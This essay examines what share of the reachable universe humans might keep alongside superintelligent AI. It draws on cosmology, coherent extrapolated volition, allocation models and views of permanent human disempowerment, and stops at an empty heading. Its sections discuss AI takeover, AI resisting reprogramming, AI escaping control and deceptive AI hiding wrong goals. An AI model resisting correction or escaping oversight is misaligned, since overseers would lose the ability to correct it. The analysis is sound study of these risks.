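# How much of the long-run future humans would keep alongside superintelligent AI

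## What is being divided, and the outcomes compared

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in every domain that matters for directing events, and nobody has built it yet. Much of the writing about its effects covers the first years after its arrival, but some covers a far longer period. A civilisation that starts from Earth could in principle spread through space for billions of years and use the matter and energy of other stars. If superintelligent AI exists by then, humans may decide how to use some of those resources and AI systems may decide the rest. Opinions on the human share range from nearly everything to nothing.

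The total is called the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is very large but finite, and physicists can estimate its size.

### The reachable universe

Only some galaxies can ever be reached, because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Gravity binds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies into the Local Group, which expansion does not pull apart. Galaxies beyond the group are receding, so the distance to them grows while a spacecraft is on its way. If a galaxy is far enough away, even light making the same journey would never arrive.

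The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out where that limit lies. He measures comoving distance, which leaves out the expansion so that galaxies keep roughly fixed places on the map, and he writes a(t) for the scale of space at time t relative to today. In a year at time t, light advances 1/a(t) light-years on this map. Adding up every year from now on gives the radius of the region that a signal leaving Earth today could reach:

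r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to infinity, ≈ 16.5 billion light-years

The sum stays finite because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years, so light moves more and more slowly across the map. Subtraction gives the same answer. Light that set out at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light-years in all of time and has covered 46.4 billion so far, which leaves 16.5 billion. Ord proposes calling the sphere of that radius the "affectable universe", and cosmologists call its edge the event horizon.

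Ord calculates that the sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, using a density of 0.0009 galaxies in each cube a million light-years on a side, and rounds this to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. This is less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe. He puts the number of stars in the sphere between 10²¹ and 10²³. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which matches Ord's limit. Both calculations assume that expansion keeps accelerating, so the match is a check on his arithmetic more than on the physics.

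That assumption could fail. In ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, dark energy (the unknown cause of the acceleration) is constant in space and time. Constant dark energy has w = −1, where w is its pressure divided by its energy density. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of that value. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If w were greater than −1/3, the limit would disappear, and if it were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

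Even on the standard model, 20 billion galaxies is an upper limit. Craft that travel at a steady fraction f of the speed of light reach f times as far and so find f³ times as many galaxies; at a tenth of light speed, that is a thousandth of the total. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, examined whether the journey is feasible. They assumed a self-copying machine of 30 grams, added the rocket it would need to brake on arrival, and considered launches at 50%, 80% and 99% of light speed. They estimated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to begin settling the whole reachable universe. A summary of their paper on the forum LessWrong, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, puts the number of reachable galaxies at 116 million, 762 million and 4.13 billion for the three speeds.

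These counts are well below Ord's. At half the speed of light, his cube rule gives about 2.5 billion galaxies, while the summary gives 116 million. Part of the gap is probably due to the rule's assumption that craft keep regaining their speed along the way, whereas a coasting craft slows down as space expands. That assumption explains little of the difference near the speed of light, which is still almost fivefold.

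A civilisation may be able to use only a small fraction of the matter it reaches. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and Ord knows of no good way to use dark matter and suspects that the gas may be too sparse. Other civilisations may also want the usable matter. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled what happens when two expanding civilisations meet, and found that almost any plausible sighting of another one would mean some limit on our own expansion. Astronomers have seen no sign of one so far.

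### What a year of delay costs

The reachable region is shrinking. Its radius falls by about one light-year a year, because each year light loses a year of travelling time at today's scale. Writers on the subject often quote the resulting loss as one part in five billion a year, a figure that comes from Ord and is easy to check. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so a small proportional fall in radius produces three times that fall in volume:

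3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 5.5 billion

With 17.5 billion galaxies in the sphere, that comes to about three galaxies a year, as Ord also finds. The fraction does not depend on the number of galaxies, which is the least certain number in the calculation. It also depends little on the speed of travel, because the radius that slower craft can reach is smaller but shrinks in the same proportion.

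Ord works out the loss for much longer delays too.

| Delay before setting out | Part of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything outside the Local Group |

Delays in AI development are on a human timescale, so by the same arithmetic they would lose only a tiny fraction. If delaying superintelligence by a century delayed the departure by a full century, the loss would be one part in 55 million, or roughly 300 galaxies.

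In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gives an older and more alarming figure, which instead counts the lives that could have existed if the resources were already in use. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. At those rates, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ simulated lives. If the people were biological, with 10 billion around each star, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives for each second of delay.

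Bostrom's loss consists of sunlight that goes unused, while Ord's consists of galaxies that move out of reach. Bostrom gives no yearly fraction, but he estimates that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. One percent spread over 10 million years is one part in a billion a year, so his estimate implies a yearly loss below that, which is consistent with Ord's figure. This tiny fraction can still amount to an enormous number of lives because the total is so large.

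The starlight wasted before a civilisation arrives would matter little if it had the technology to draw energy from matter falling into black holes. Ord points out that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter that falls into a black hole through an accretion disk, the hot disk of material circling it, gives off 5.7% of its mass as energy.

### A scale of shares

Physical reference points make fractions this small easier to picture. Ord estimates the power available to civilisations of several sizes: the sunlight that falls on Earth, the output of the Sun, the light of the Milky Way and the light of the whole affectable universe. Dividing each estimate by the one for the affectable universe gives its share of the total.

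In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), Toby Newberry estimates how many people the same resources could support. For digital minds (people who exist as computer programs), he assumes that 1% of the available power goes to running them and that each needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does. The figures in the table's one percent row come from dividing those in the bottom row.

| Share of the whole | What it amounts to | Power in watts (Ord) | Digital minds at one time (Newberry) |
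|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | The sunlight that falls on Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | One star like the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | One galaxy like the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁴ |
| 0.01 | Ten million Milky Ways | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴² |
| 1 | Everything within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴⁴ |

The errors within rows are not small, but the differences between rows are far larger. The Milky Way is one part in 20 billion if we count galaxies by number, but about one part in a billion if we use Ord's figures for starlight. The estimates of digital minds agree more closely than one might expect. Bostrom's figures for computing imply 10²⁵ minds per star, and Newberry would get the same number if he assumed the minds used all of the star's power instead of 1%.

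Newberry's figures for biological people seem to contain an error. He starts with 11 billion people on Earth and multiplies by two billion, because the Sun emits about two billion times the energy that Earth receives. This gives 20 quintillion people (2 × 10¹⁹) for the Solar System. For the Milky Way, he describes multiplying that figure by 100 billion stars, which gives 2 × 10³⁰, but his published number is 10²⁵. The apparent error carries over into his biological estimate for the affectable universe.

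All these numbers assume minds that run on starlight while the stars shine. Ord describes a strategy of waiting to use the energy until the universe is colder. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature (Landauer's principle), and the universe is cooling as it expands. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computation as today. Hardware may never work at such temperatures, and Ord notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel disputed the usefulness of the approach in 2019. If it did work, it would multiply what every share could support without changing the shares themselves.

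A small share of the endowment can still be a large amount. Humanity now commands about 12 trillion watts, roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁴ of the endowment. If humans ended up with one galaxy like the Milky Way, a billionth of the endowment, and ten billion people divided that galaxy equally, each would have at least ten stars. The sunlight that falls on Earth is a far smaller share, which is why how much an AI would give up by sparing the planet matters so much to arguments about human survival.

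### Control and benefit

"Humanity's share" can mean two things. The human-controlled share is the fraction of resources whose use humans decide, either directly or through institutions they can change. The human-benefiting share is the fraction used for humans' benefit, whoever decides. If an AI ran every galaxy for humans' benefit, did it well, and took no orders, the controlled share would be near zero and the benefiting share near one. Whether humans would have lost the future depends on which share one cares about, and people who disagree about humanity's prospects are sometimes measuring different shares.

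Neither share tells us how the resources divide among humans. If one dictator controlled everything, the human-controlled share would be one.

Distance also limits what humans can control from Earth. Ord calculates that a craft could travel at most 8.2 billion light-years from Earth and still return or send back a report that would arrive. About two billion galaxies lie within that distance, a tenth of his rounded total. Anyone who travels further can never consult Earth again, and in about 150 billion years every group of galaxies will lose contact with every other. Humans can control the distant part of the endowment only by going there themselves or by sending machines that follow instructions set in advance. To control nearly all of the endowment, humans would therefore need either very widespread settlement or very reliable AI.

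### The outcomes

How much of the future humans keep depends first on the AI's goals and on whether humans can overrule it. An aligned AI has goals that favour humans. This can mean promoting their welfare, following their present wishes, or following the wishes they would have after careful thought, and these three aims could lead to very different uses of a galaxy. A controllable AI is one that humans can correct, redirect or shut down, whatever the AI would prefer.

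In the first outcome, superintelligence is aligned and controllable. Humans keep the final say, so the share they control can be large, though they may choose to leave much of the endowment alone or to hand decisions over. In the second, superintelligence is aligned but beyond human control. Nobody can correct it, and what humans receive depends on its goals, including whether those goals give any weight to people deciding things for themselves.

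The third outcome is misaligned superintelligence that humans cannot control. It may come about through a takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power by means humans did not agree to. A misaligned AI might have no concern for humans, or it might be weakly aligned, caring about them to some degree but mainly about other things. On the scale above, a small degree of concern could leave humans with anything from the sunlight on one planet to a galaxy, or with nothing if the AI's other goals outweigh it.

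An AI with the wrong goals that humans can still shut down does not need its own category, because either its overseers correct it, which leads to the first outcome, or it escapes their control, which leads to the third.

Slowed development is a different sort of thing. It means that governments or AI companies take longer to build superintelligence than they could, and when they do build it, one of the three outcomes follows. It is a path that changes the odds. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of the three outcomes in the order above, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the share that humans would have in each, using the same meaning of "share" throughout. Then:

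expected share = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃

A slowdown of T years may change the probabilities. If it delays the departure by the same T years, it also multiplies the whole sum by about 1 − T/5,500,000,000. For a slowdown of a century, that factor is below one by about two parts in a hundred million, so on this measure the case for or against slowing down depends almost entirely on whether the odds improve.

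### The kinds of evidence

Estimates of the endowment's size and the yearly loss come from physics and rest on measurements. Ord's calculation of the radius is simple enough to repeat in a spreadsheet. These estimates limit how much there is to divide, but they don't show who gets it.

Economists make assumptions about, for example, who owns the machines, how well AI can replace human labour and whether property rights hold, then use models to derive what share of income or resources people would keep. The derivation may be exact, but the assumptions are simplified, and most describe economies in which humans still enforce the rules. No published model appears to compare all the outcomes in one framework.

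The remaining evidence consists of researchers' personal estimates, such as the probability of a takeover or the share that a weakly aligned AI would leave humans. Newberry's model of future lives combines such judgements with physics. It takes the energy of stars and galaxies as given, and readers enter their own probability that humanity will ever settle them. Estimates about superintelligence depend even more on judgement, because no superintelligence has been observed, so there are no past cases against which to check forecasts.

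## How much an aligned AI beyond human control would give humanity

An AI that nobody can correct could still use almost the whole cosmic endowment on humanity's behalf, even if humans controlled little or none of it. The argument is that people who direct a superintelligence may misjudge their own interests, quarrel over the galaxies or use the AI against one another. An AI that already wanted what humanity would want after careful thought would have no operators to mislead it and no reason to keep resources for other purposes.

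### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known description of such goals is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He starts by distinguishing a person's decision from their volition. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but giving it to him would not help him. His volition is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

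Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same step to all of humankind and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would also have to model how people influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that he hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would exclude the killing from Fred's volition, but an AI that only obeyed orders would have no grounds to do so. Yudkowsky also imagines a genie that warns its owner about a fatal wish, then grants it if the owner insists. He sees little moral difference between giving someone that genie and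 shooting them.

Human wishes conflict, so the procedure needs a rule for combining them. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He named three things that should make the AI more cautious:

- **Spread:** the AI cannot predict what a person would come to want.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other.
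- **Distance:** the person as they are now would struggle to understand the wish that the AI attributes to them.

All three should weaken the case for steering humanity towards a particular future more than they weaken the case for preventing one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we cannot grasp. The AI should not press cheesecake on anyone today, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If human wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

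This caution affects how soon humanity would get its share. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed that galaxies should not go to waste but disagreed about what to do with them, the AI would leave that question open. On Ord's figures, humanity would lose little even by waiting a very long time, and the AI could also send craft ahead to secure the galaxies while humanity decided.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that would do what most currently existing humans would want, to the extent that their extrapolated wishes predictably agree. Future people, animals and AI systems would have no vote of their own, and would benefit only if existing humans, on reflection, wanted them to. Humanity might well want that, and might fill most of the galaxies with minds that no one today would recognise as human.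 Resources used in this way count towards the human-benefiting share only in the broad sense that they carry out human wishes.

CEV also need not mean permanent rule by an AI. In an online discussion from the same period, Yudkowsky said that humanity's extrapolated volition would decide what the AI's own code should be, rather than being an external goal for the AI to satisfy. It might even choose to replace the AI with something else. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the paper obsolete almost immediately because it confused a procedure for starting an AI with a description of a pleasant world to live in. The wiki also lists as remaining problems the great difficulty of implementing CEV and the possibility that human values would never converge.

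### Soares's estimates

In 2022, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted possible futures into seven grades and gave rough probabilities for each grade in several scenarios. In the scenario he calls "ASI-boosted humans", people have solved every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. He gave that scenario about a 100% chance of reaching the top grade, in which the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value.

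Soares's other scenarios show how much he thinks the AI contributes. The table below covers two in which humans never build superintelligence, with his odds converted to percentages.

| Grade | Meaning | Humans never build superintelligence | They never build it, and aliens never interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of potential value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as filling the reachable universe with excellent human civilisations | 15% | 68% |
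| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | about 0 | about 0 |

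For misaligned superintelligence, he put roughly 90% on a universe with little or no conscious experience and the remaining 10% on something better.

Soares described his numbers as off-the-cuff and did not derive them from a quantitative model. His 100% figure for aligned AI also follows almost directly from how he set up the scenario. A reader on the Alignment Forum objected that he was asking how likely a good outcome is given a machine that creates good outcomes. Another participant replied that most people would agree with the estimate, and that any disagreement would mostly come from how they define words such as "good" and "ideally". We can therefore learn little from the 100% about whether anyone could build such an AI, or how far a real one would fall short of the ideal.

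In the table's first column, he assumed a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually take over our part of the universe, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep it. Without aliens, the combined probability of the two utopias rises from 18% to 82%. He expects people without superintelligence to do fairly well if left alone, but still to lose most of what an aligned AI could have achieved.

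The table compares an uncontrolled AI with having no superintelligence, so none of this shows how it compares with a controlled one. Humans who controlled a superintelligence would also have its help against aliens and with hard decisions. Soares himself thinks an aligned AI might set up some guardrails and then return many choices about the future to humans.

Soares's grades measure how valuable a future is, and by his standards a future can be better even if humans hold a smaller share of its resources. For example, he suspects that meeting friendly aliens would improve the future, even though humans would then have fewer galaxies.

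### Growiec's condition for a good future

The economist Jakub Growiec asked in January 2026 what a good future for humanity would look like if a superintelligence ruled. His answer relies on CEV, but he starts by arguing that people generally try to maximise their control over their surroundings. They try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing all three. Markets, courts and democracies settle the resulting conflicts, though often badly. Growiec infers that humanity, on reflection, would want to control as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible and be subordinate to no one.

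Growiec thinks a ruling superintelligence would be good for humanity only if it maximised humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and kept improving its understanding of what that is, adjusting its interpretation as technology opened up new possibilities. It could also never drift towards expanding its control at human expense. He rejects a fixed doctrine as a substitute because he sees every religion, political programme and ethical theory as at best a simplified model of what humanity wants, and thinks the most rigid of them have failed worst in practice.

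He does not think anyone knows how to give an AI these goals. Developers cannot write a chosen goal precisely into current AI systems, and they do not fully know what goals their systems already have. Even an AI with a correct goal would also try to survive and gain resources, because both help with almost any aim. A superintelligence would therefore resist attempts to reprogram it and compete with people for electricity and minerals.

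Growiec says he cannot imagine any concrete path to the good outcome. He also suspects that humanity's CEV includes refusing to accept an effective loss of control, so even a peaceful and apparently benevolent takeover might be a dystopia. He admits he cannot prove this.

These two positions are in tension. If the only good ruler is an AI that carries out humanity's considered wishes, and those wishes forbid such a ruler, then an AI with the right goals would return power or never take it. Yudkowsky's version allows this, because the extrapolated volition can replace the AI. Humans would then control a large share of the future, but only as long as the AI kept its goals, because they would have no way to enforce the arrangement.

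Growiec's suspicion also depends on his premise about control, which he supports with broad observations about history and psychology. People often give up control, to doctors and pilots for example, but they usually keep a way to take it back. This suggests that they object more to losing control irreversibly than to letting someone else decide.

### A simple allocation model

The optimistic case assumes that the AI cares only about what humans want. A real AI might also have other aims, such as the welfare of other AI systems, scientific knowledge or something that developers instilled by accident. The following model uses assumed inputs throughout to illustrate how the human share depends on any such aims.

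Let s be the share of the endowment that the AI uses for humans' sake, and let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to humans. It values the human share at u(s) and the remainder at v(1−s), with both measured on a comparable scale. It chooses s to make this total as large as possible:

w·u(s) + (1−w)·v(1−s)

The answer depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value, so the shapes of u and v matter as well as w.

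Suppose first that value is logarithmic in resources for both humans and the AI. Each doubling of resources then adds the same amount of value, so an extra galaxy is worth much more to a side that has few of them. If the AI gives humans a weight w and a share s of the endowment, the weighted total is greatest when w/s = (1−w)/(1−s), which gives s = w. An AI that gives humans a weight of 10% therefore uses 10% of the endowment for them. Many people probably imagine something close to this when they picture an AI that cares about humans "somewhat".

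With linear value, a galaxy is worth the same however many a side already has. If the AI puts weight w on the human share and 1−w on its other aims, moving one galaxy from those aims to humans changes the total in proportion to w − (1−w), or 2w − 1. If w is above one half, every transfer raises the total, so humans receive everything. If it is below one half, they receive nothing. At exactly one half, any division is equally good. When w is close to one half, a small change in the AI's goals could therefore determine who receives the whole endowment.

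In the remaining case, human welfare saturates while the AI's other aims are linear. People get most of the benefit from a modest amount of resources, and further galaxies add almost nothing. One way to write this is u = 1 − exp(−s/k), where k sets how much is needed. A share of k provides 63% of all the welfare that resources could bring, another k provides 63% of what was still missing, and so on. The AI keeps adding to the human share until a little more would do as much good elsewhere:

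(w/k)·exp(−s/k) = 1 − w

Solving for s gives:

s = k·ln[w / ((1−w)k)]

If k is 10⁻⁹, roughly one galaxy like the Milky Way, the human share is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, or 16 such galaxies, when w = 0.01. It is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 25 galaxies, when w = 0.99. This increase in w raises the AI's concern for humans relative to its other aims almost ten-thousandfold but gives humans only nine more galaxies.

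The extra concern adds so little to the human share because human welfare is already within one part in ten million of its maximum with 16 galaxies. The AI would achieve almost nothing by giving humans a 26th galaxy, but could make full use of it for its other aims. For the human share to reach even 1%, w would have to be 0.999… with more than four million nines. Humans get the whole endowment only at w = 1, when the AI has no other use for resources.

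Changing k has a much larger effect than changing w, as these results from the formula show.

| Resources that set the scale of human welfare (k) | w = 0.01 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth, 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| One galaxy like the Milky Way, 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One percent of the endowment, 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.046 | 0.092 |

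In the first two rows, the share hardly depends on how much the AI cares about human welfare, but in the last row it does, because human welfare then requires a noticeable part of the endowment. Humans receive nothing if w/(1−w) is no greater than k, because even the first resources are then worth more to the AI elsewhere. With k at one galaxy, that happens when w is about a billionth or less.

Nobody knows how to compare a human life with whatever else an AI might value, so the ratio between the two scales is a choice. If human value rises linearly with resources, doubling the weight on it could change humanity's share from nothing to everything, whereas the same doubling adds less than one galaxy if human welfare levels off. The exact curve also makes fairly little difference, as long as the benefit of extra resources falls quickly.

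The model assumes that the AI weighs its aims by adding them up. An AI that kept promises, or followed a rule reserving a fixed part of the endowment for humans, could leave them far more than the formula predicts. An AI that gave its other aims strict priority could leave humans nothing, even with a large w. The model also assumes that the AI's other aims could always use more galaxies. If they couldn't, and human wishes were linear, the AI would keep about 25 galaxies for its other aims and use the rest for humans, even with w at 0.01.

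### Welfare and wishes

Much therefore depends on what the AI is aligned with. If it cared about the welfare of the people alive today, the benefit of giving them more resources would probably level off. Sixteen galaxies divided among ten billion people would provide at least 160 stars each, and it is hard to see why personal comfort, health or safety would require more. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post similarly expected their own selfish desires to be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest of the endowment for the welfare of other minds.

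An aligned AI beyond human control could be devoted to human welfare and still give more than 99.99999% of the endowment to something else, without anyone alive suffering or dying early. This resembles the forecast by Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, that humanity will survive with a very small permanent share.

However, welfare does not always saturate. If the AI counted the welfare of everyone who could exist, each additional galaxy could support more people, and total welfare would rise in proportion to resources. Newberry's estimates for digital minds show how large that total could become. Human value would then be linear in resources, and humans would receive everything or nothing depending on w. The AI's view of population ethics, including whether creating additional happy people makes the world better, could matter more than how much it cared about the people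 already alive.

Most people have no settled opinion about what should happen in a galaxy five billion light-years away, so an AI that followed only their current wishes would have little guidance about distant galaxies. It might take the lack of guidance as permission to use those galaxies for its own aims, or it might hold them until someone had a view. Developers would need to decide beforehand which it should do, because distant galaxies make up nearly everything there is to divide.

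People's considered wishes are more likely to extend that far. On reflection, they might want the universe filled with happy lives, art or other minds, or might want large parts of it left alone. Some of these wishes are linear in resources, meaning that each additional galaxy matters as much as the one before, even though they have little to do with the wisher's own comfort. An AI that wanted the universe used as humans would choose could therefore have strong reason to devote even the last galaxy to human purposes.

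A mixture of the two kinds of wish shows how much of the human interest needs to be linear. Suppose that a fraction a of what humans want saturates and the rest is linear, with the AI's other aims still linear:

u(s) = a·[1 − exp(−s/k)] + (1−a)·s

Once comfort needs are met, only the linear part of what humans want competes with the AI's other aims. Humans receive everything if w(1−a) is greater than 1−w, that is, if w exceeds 1/(2−a). This threshold is 0.67 if half of what they want is linear, and 0.91 if only a tenth is. Below the threshold, the human share falls back to a few tens of galaxies when k is one galaxy. These inputs are again assumed, but the example suggests that two AI systems with the same degree of concern for people could leave them shares that differ by a factor of tens of millions.

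The gap matters most to people who care about the size and quality of the whole future. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or misaligned AI takeover is not enough, because a future that humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible. For example, a superintelligence could keep everyone comfortable but use the other galaxies for something worthless. If it used them for something of great value in itself, the future might be good even though the human share would be just as small.

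### Goals that nobody can check or correct

The optimistic argument depends on the AI having exactly the right goals, and people would get no second chance with an AI they could not control. Yudkowsky gave two examples of plausible goals going wrong. An AI trained with a reward button to please people might cover the solar system with ever larger numerical records of reward, and one trained to make humans smile might cover it with tiny smiley faces. He ranked choosing a good goal as the second hardest of three problems, behind designing a framework for goals that would not automatically wipe out humanity.

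CEV makes the goals especially difficult to check. If an AI announced a plan that nobody liked, it could reply that people would approve if they knew more. That might be true, but a mistaken or deceptive AI could say the same thing. Checking is even harder under Yudkowsky's measure of distance, because the extrapolated wishes that differ most from present ones are also those that present people are least able to understand. He saw the danger in human politics and advised against believing a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions would apply to an AI, but that leaves the AI's word as the main evidence that it is extrapolating correctly.

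The shutdown rule in his proposal could stop an AI that recognised human wishes as too chaotic, but it would not stop one that had confidently extrapolated the wrong thing, because the same faulty reasoning would decide whether to shut down. Arbital therefore presents CEV as a target only for people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals.

Defenders of uncontrolled AI can reply that human controllers make mistakes too. Growiec provides much of the evidence, although he does not draw their conclusion. He points out that individually cautious people often take great risks as a group, because competition pushes them to act before a rival does. He expects one of a handful of company heads or politicians to decide to launch superintelligence without humanity's consent. A controller might also use the AI to take power. Even well-meaning controllers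 may give poor instructions when a superintelligence offers them options they have no concepts for.

A simple calculation, again with assumed inputs, can compare the two kinds of error. Let q be the probability that the AI's goals are right from the start. Let c be the probability that human overseers would find and correct wrong goals, and let h be the fraction of the endowment that they would put to good use in spite of their own mistakes. If uncorrected wrong goals leave humans nothing, the expected human-benefiting share is:

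without human control: q

with human control: h·[q + (1−q)c]

The two are equal when h = q/[q + (1−q)c]. Suppose that overseers would correct wrong goals 80% of the time. If there is an even chance that the goals are right, the threshold for h is 0.56, so human controllers could waste 44% of the endowment and control would still do as well. If the goals are 90% likely to be right, they could waste about 8%, and at 99% they could waste less than 1%. If overseers would correct only 20% of wrong goals, human controllers could waste only about 17% at even odds.

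The argument from human error is strongest when confidence in the AI's goals is already very high, which is the condition Arbital attaches to CEV. The argument is weak while nobody can check those goals, unless human controllers would waste most of what they held.

The calculation also assumes that people choose only once. They could keep control while they tested the AI and give it up later, but an AI that had escaped control might never let them take it back. Even a thousand years of testing would put almost none of the reachable universe out of reach. Soares favours a similar sequence, in which people would first align an AI well enough to stop dangerous systems from spreading, and then take as long as necessary to learn how to aim superintelligence at open-ended goals.

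Growiec considers a similar plan, in which people develop AI only while it obeys them and complements their work, and hand over power once they can prove its goals will stay aligned with humanity's. He concludes that the plan cannot succeed, because nobody knows how capable AI could become before people lost control of it. He thinks people would discover they had passed that point only after it was too late to turn back.

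## The view that humanity survives with a very small permanent share

An AI beyond human control might care enough about people to keep them alive, but not enough to give them galaxies. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that AI development is heading towards this outcome. He thinks humanity will probably survive and live well on a tiny part of the cosmic endowment, while AI systems keep the rest permanently.

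Nesov calls this permanent disempowerment, a term that other writers use more broadly. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, counts extinction as one form of it, whereas Nesov treats extinction as a separate outcome. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what disempowerment means and under what conditions humans would be disempowered by AI systems gaining power.

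Nesov also uses "the future of humanity" to mean everything that develops out of present human civilisation. In the distant future, that may include few or no biological people. AI systems with alien goals don't count as part of it unless humanity, on reflection, would accept them as a good part of its own future.

### Why an AI might spare people but keep the galaxies

The argument depends on AIs caring a little about humans. Developers train language models on a huge amount of human writing and then try, with partial success, to give them good values. Nesov thinks AIs could therefore feel about humanity the way people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if protecting them was safe and took almost no resources. For humanity to survive indefinitely, the AIs would also have to keep this concern from fading in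 their distant descendants.

Nesov also considers why powerful groups mistreat weaker ones. People keep animals in factory farms, where they suffer, because it is a cheap way to produce food, and conquerors have often exploited the people they defeated. A technologically mature superintelligence could do everything better without humans, so it would gain nothing by exploiting them and would have no practical reason to make their lives worse.

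Once an AI had set aside some matter for humans, it could also use its knowledge to make their lives as good as that amount allows. Nesov expects the systems needed for this to take up only a fraction of the matter. The AI would want to stop humans from causing damage elsewhere, perhaps by giving them no direct access to the physical world. He says it could do this without altering their minds.

Nesov expects AIs to be generous with technology and very sparing with matter, because no amount of intelligence can create more matter. An AI can invent a better medicine once and provide it to everyone, but if it gives a galaxy to humans, it can't use that galaxy for anything else. This matches the saturating case of the allocation model, in which human welfare levels off as humans get more resources.

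The conclusion depends on the AI's other aims having no natural limit. One reader of the post asked why an intelligent being would always want more, when many human traditions value restraint. Another replied that AIs content with little would probably lose out to AIs that kept expanding, unless they coordinated to prevent it. A third pointed out that the heads of trillion-dollar companies are generally less ruthless than warlords, so the greediest don't always win. Nesov's argument requires only that some of the powerful AIs want nearly everything and that the others don't stop them.

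### Life on a small share

Humans in this future might not notice the loss of other galaxies for a very long time. They could be healthy and free to run their own affairs, with lives far longer than today's. But a small share would limit anyone who wanted to keep growing, because a given amount of matter can perform only so much computation. People with little of it could never develop into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and usable energy is running low, a small share would also support fewer people or shorter lives.

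Nesov expects superintelligence to govern the world even if humanity solves alignment completely. He therefore thinks humans need a large share of the resources, but not direct power, to avoid disempowerment.

Humans might also keep real control over their own choices, as Nesov argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025). A superintelligence could probably talk a person into wanting almost anything, so what someone asked for after meeting it would be poor evidence of what they wanted. Nesov proposes considering all the lives the person could have led in which nobody rewrites their brain or manipulates them, including lives in worlds without superintelligence. The choices the person makes across those lives, taken together, would count as their own. The AI could carry out those choices but could not make them for the person.

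Nesov's method resembles coherent extrapolated volition but focuses more on people's decisions than on their values. One reader objected that people living with a superintelligence would defer to it and lose skills such as controlling their impulses. The method avoids this problem by consulting hypothetical people who never had the chance to defer, though that may not help the actual people much. Nesov also accepts that humanity might exist only as something the superintelligence imagines, which many people would not regard as survival.

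### The danger before AIs are secure

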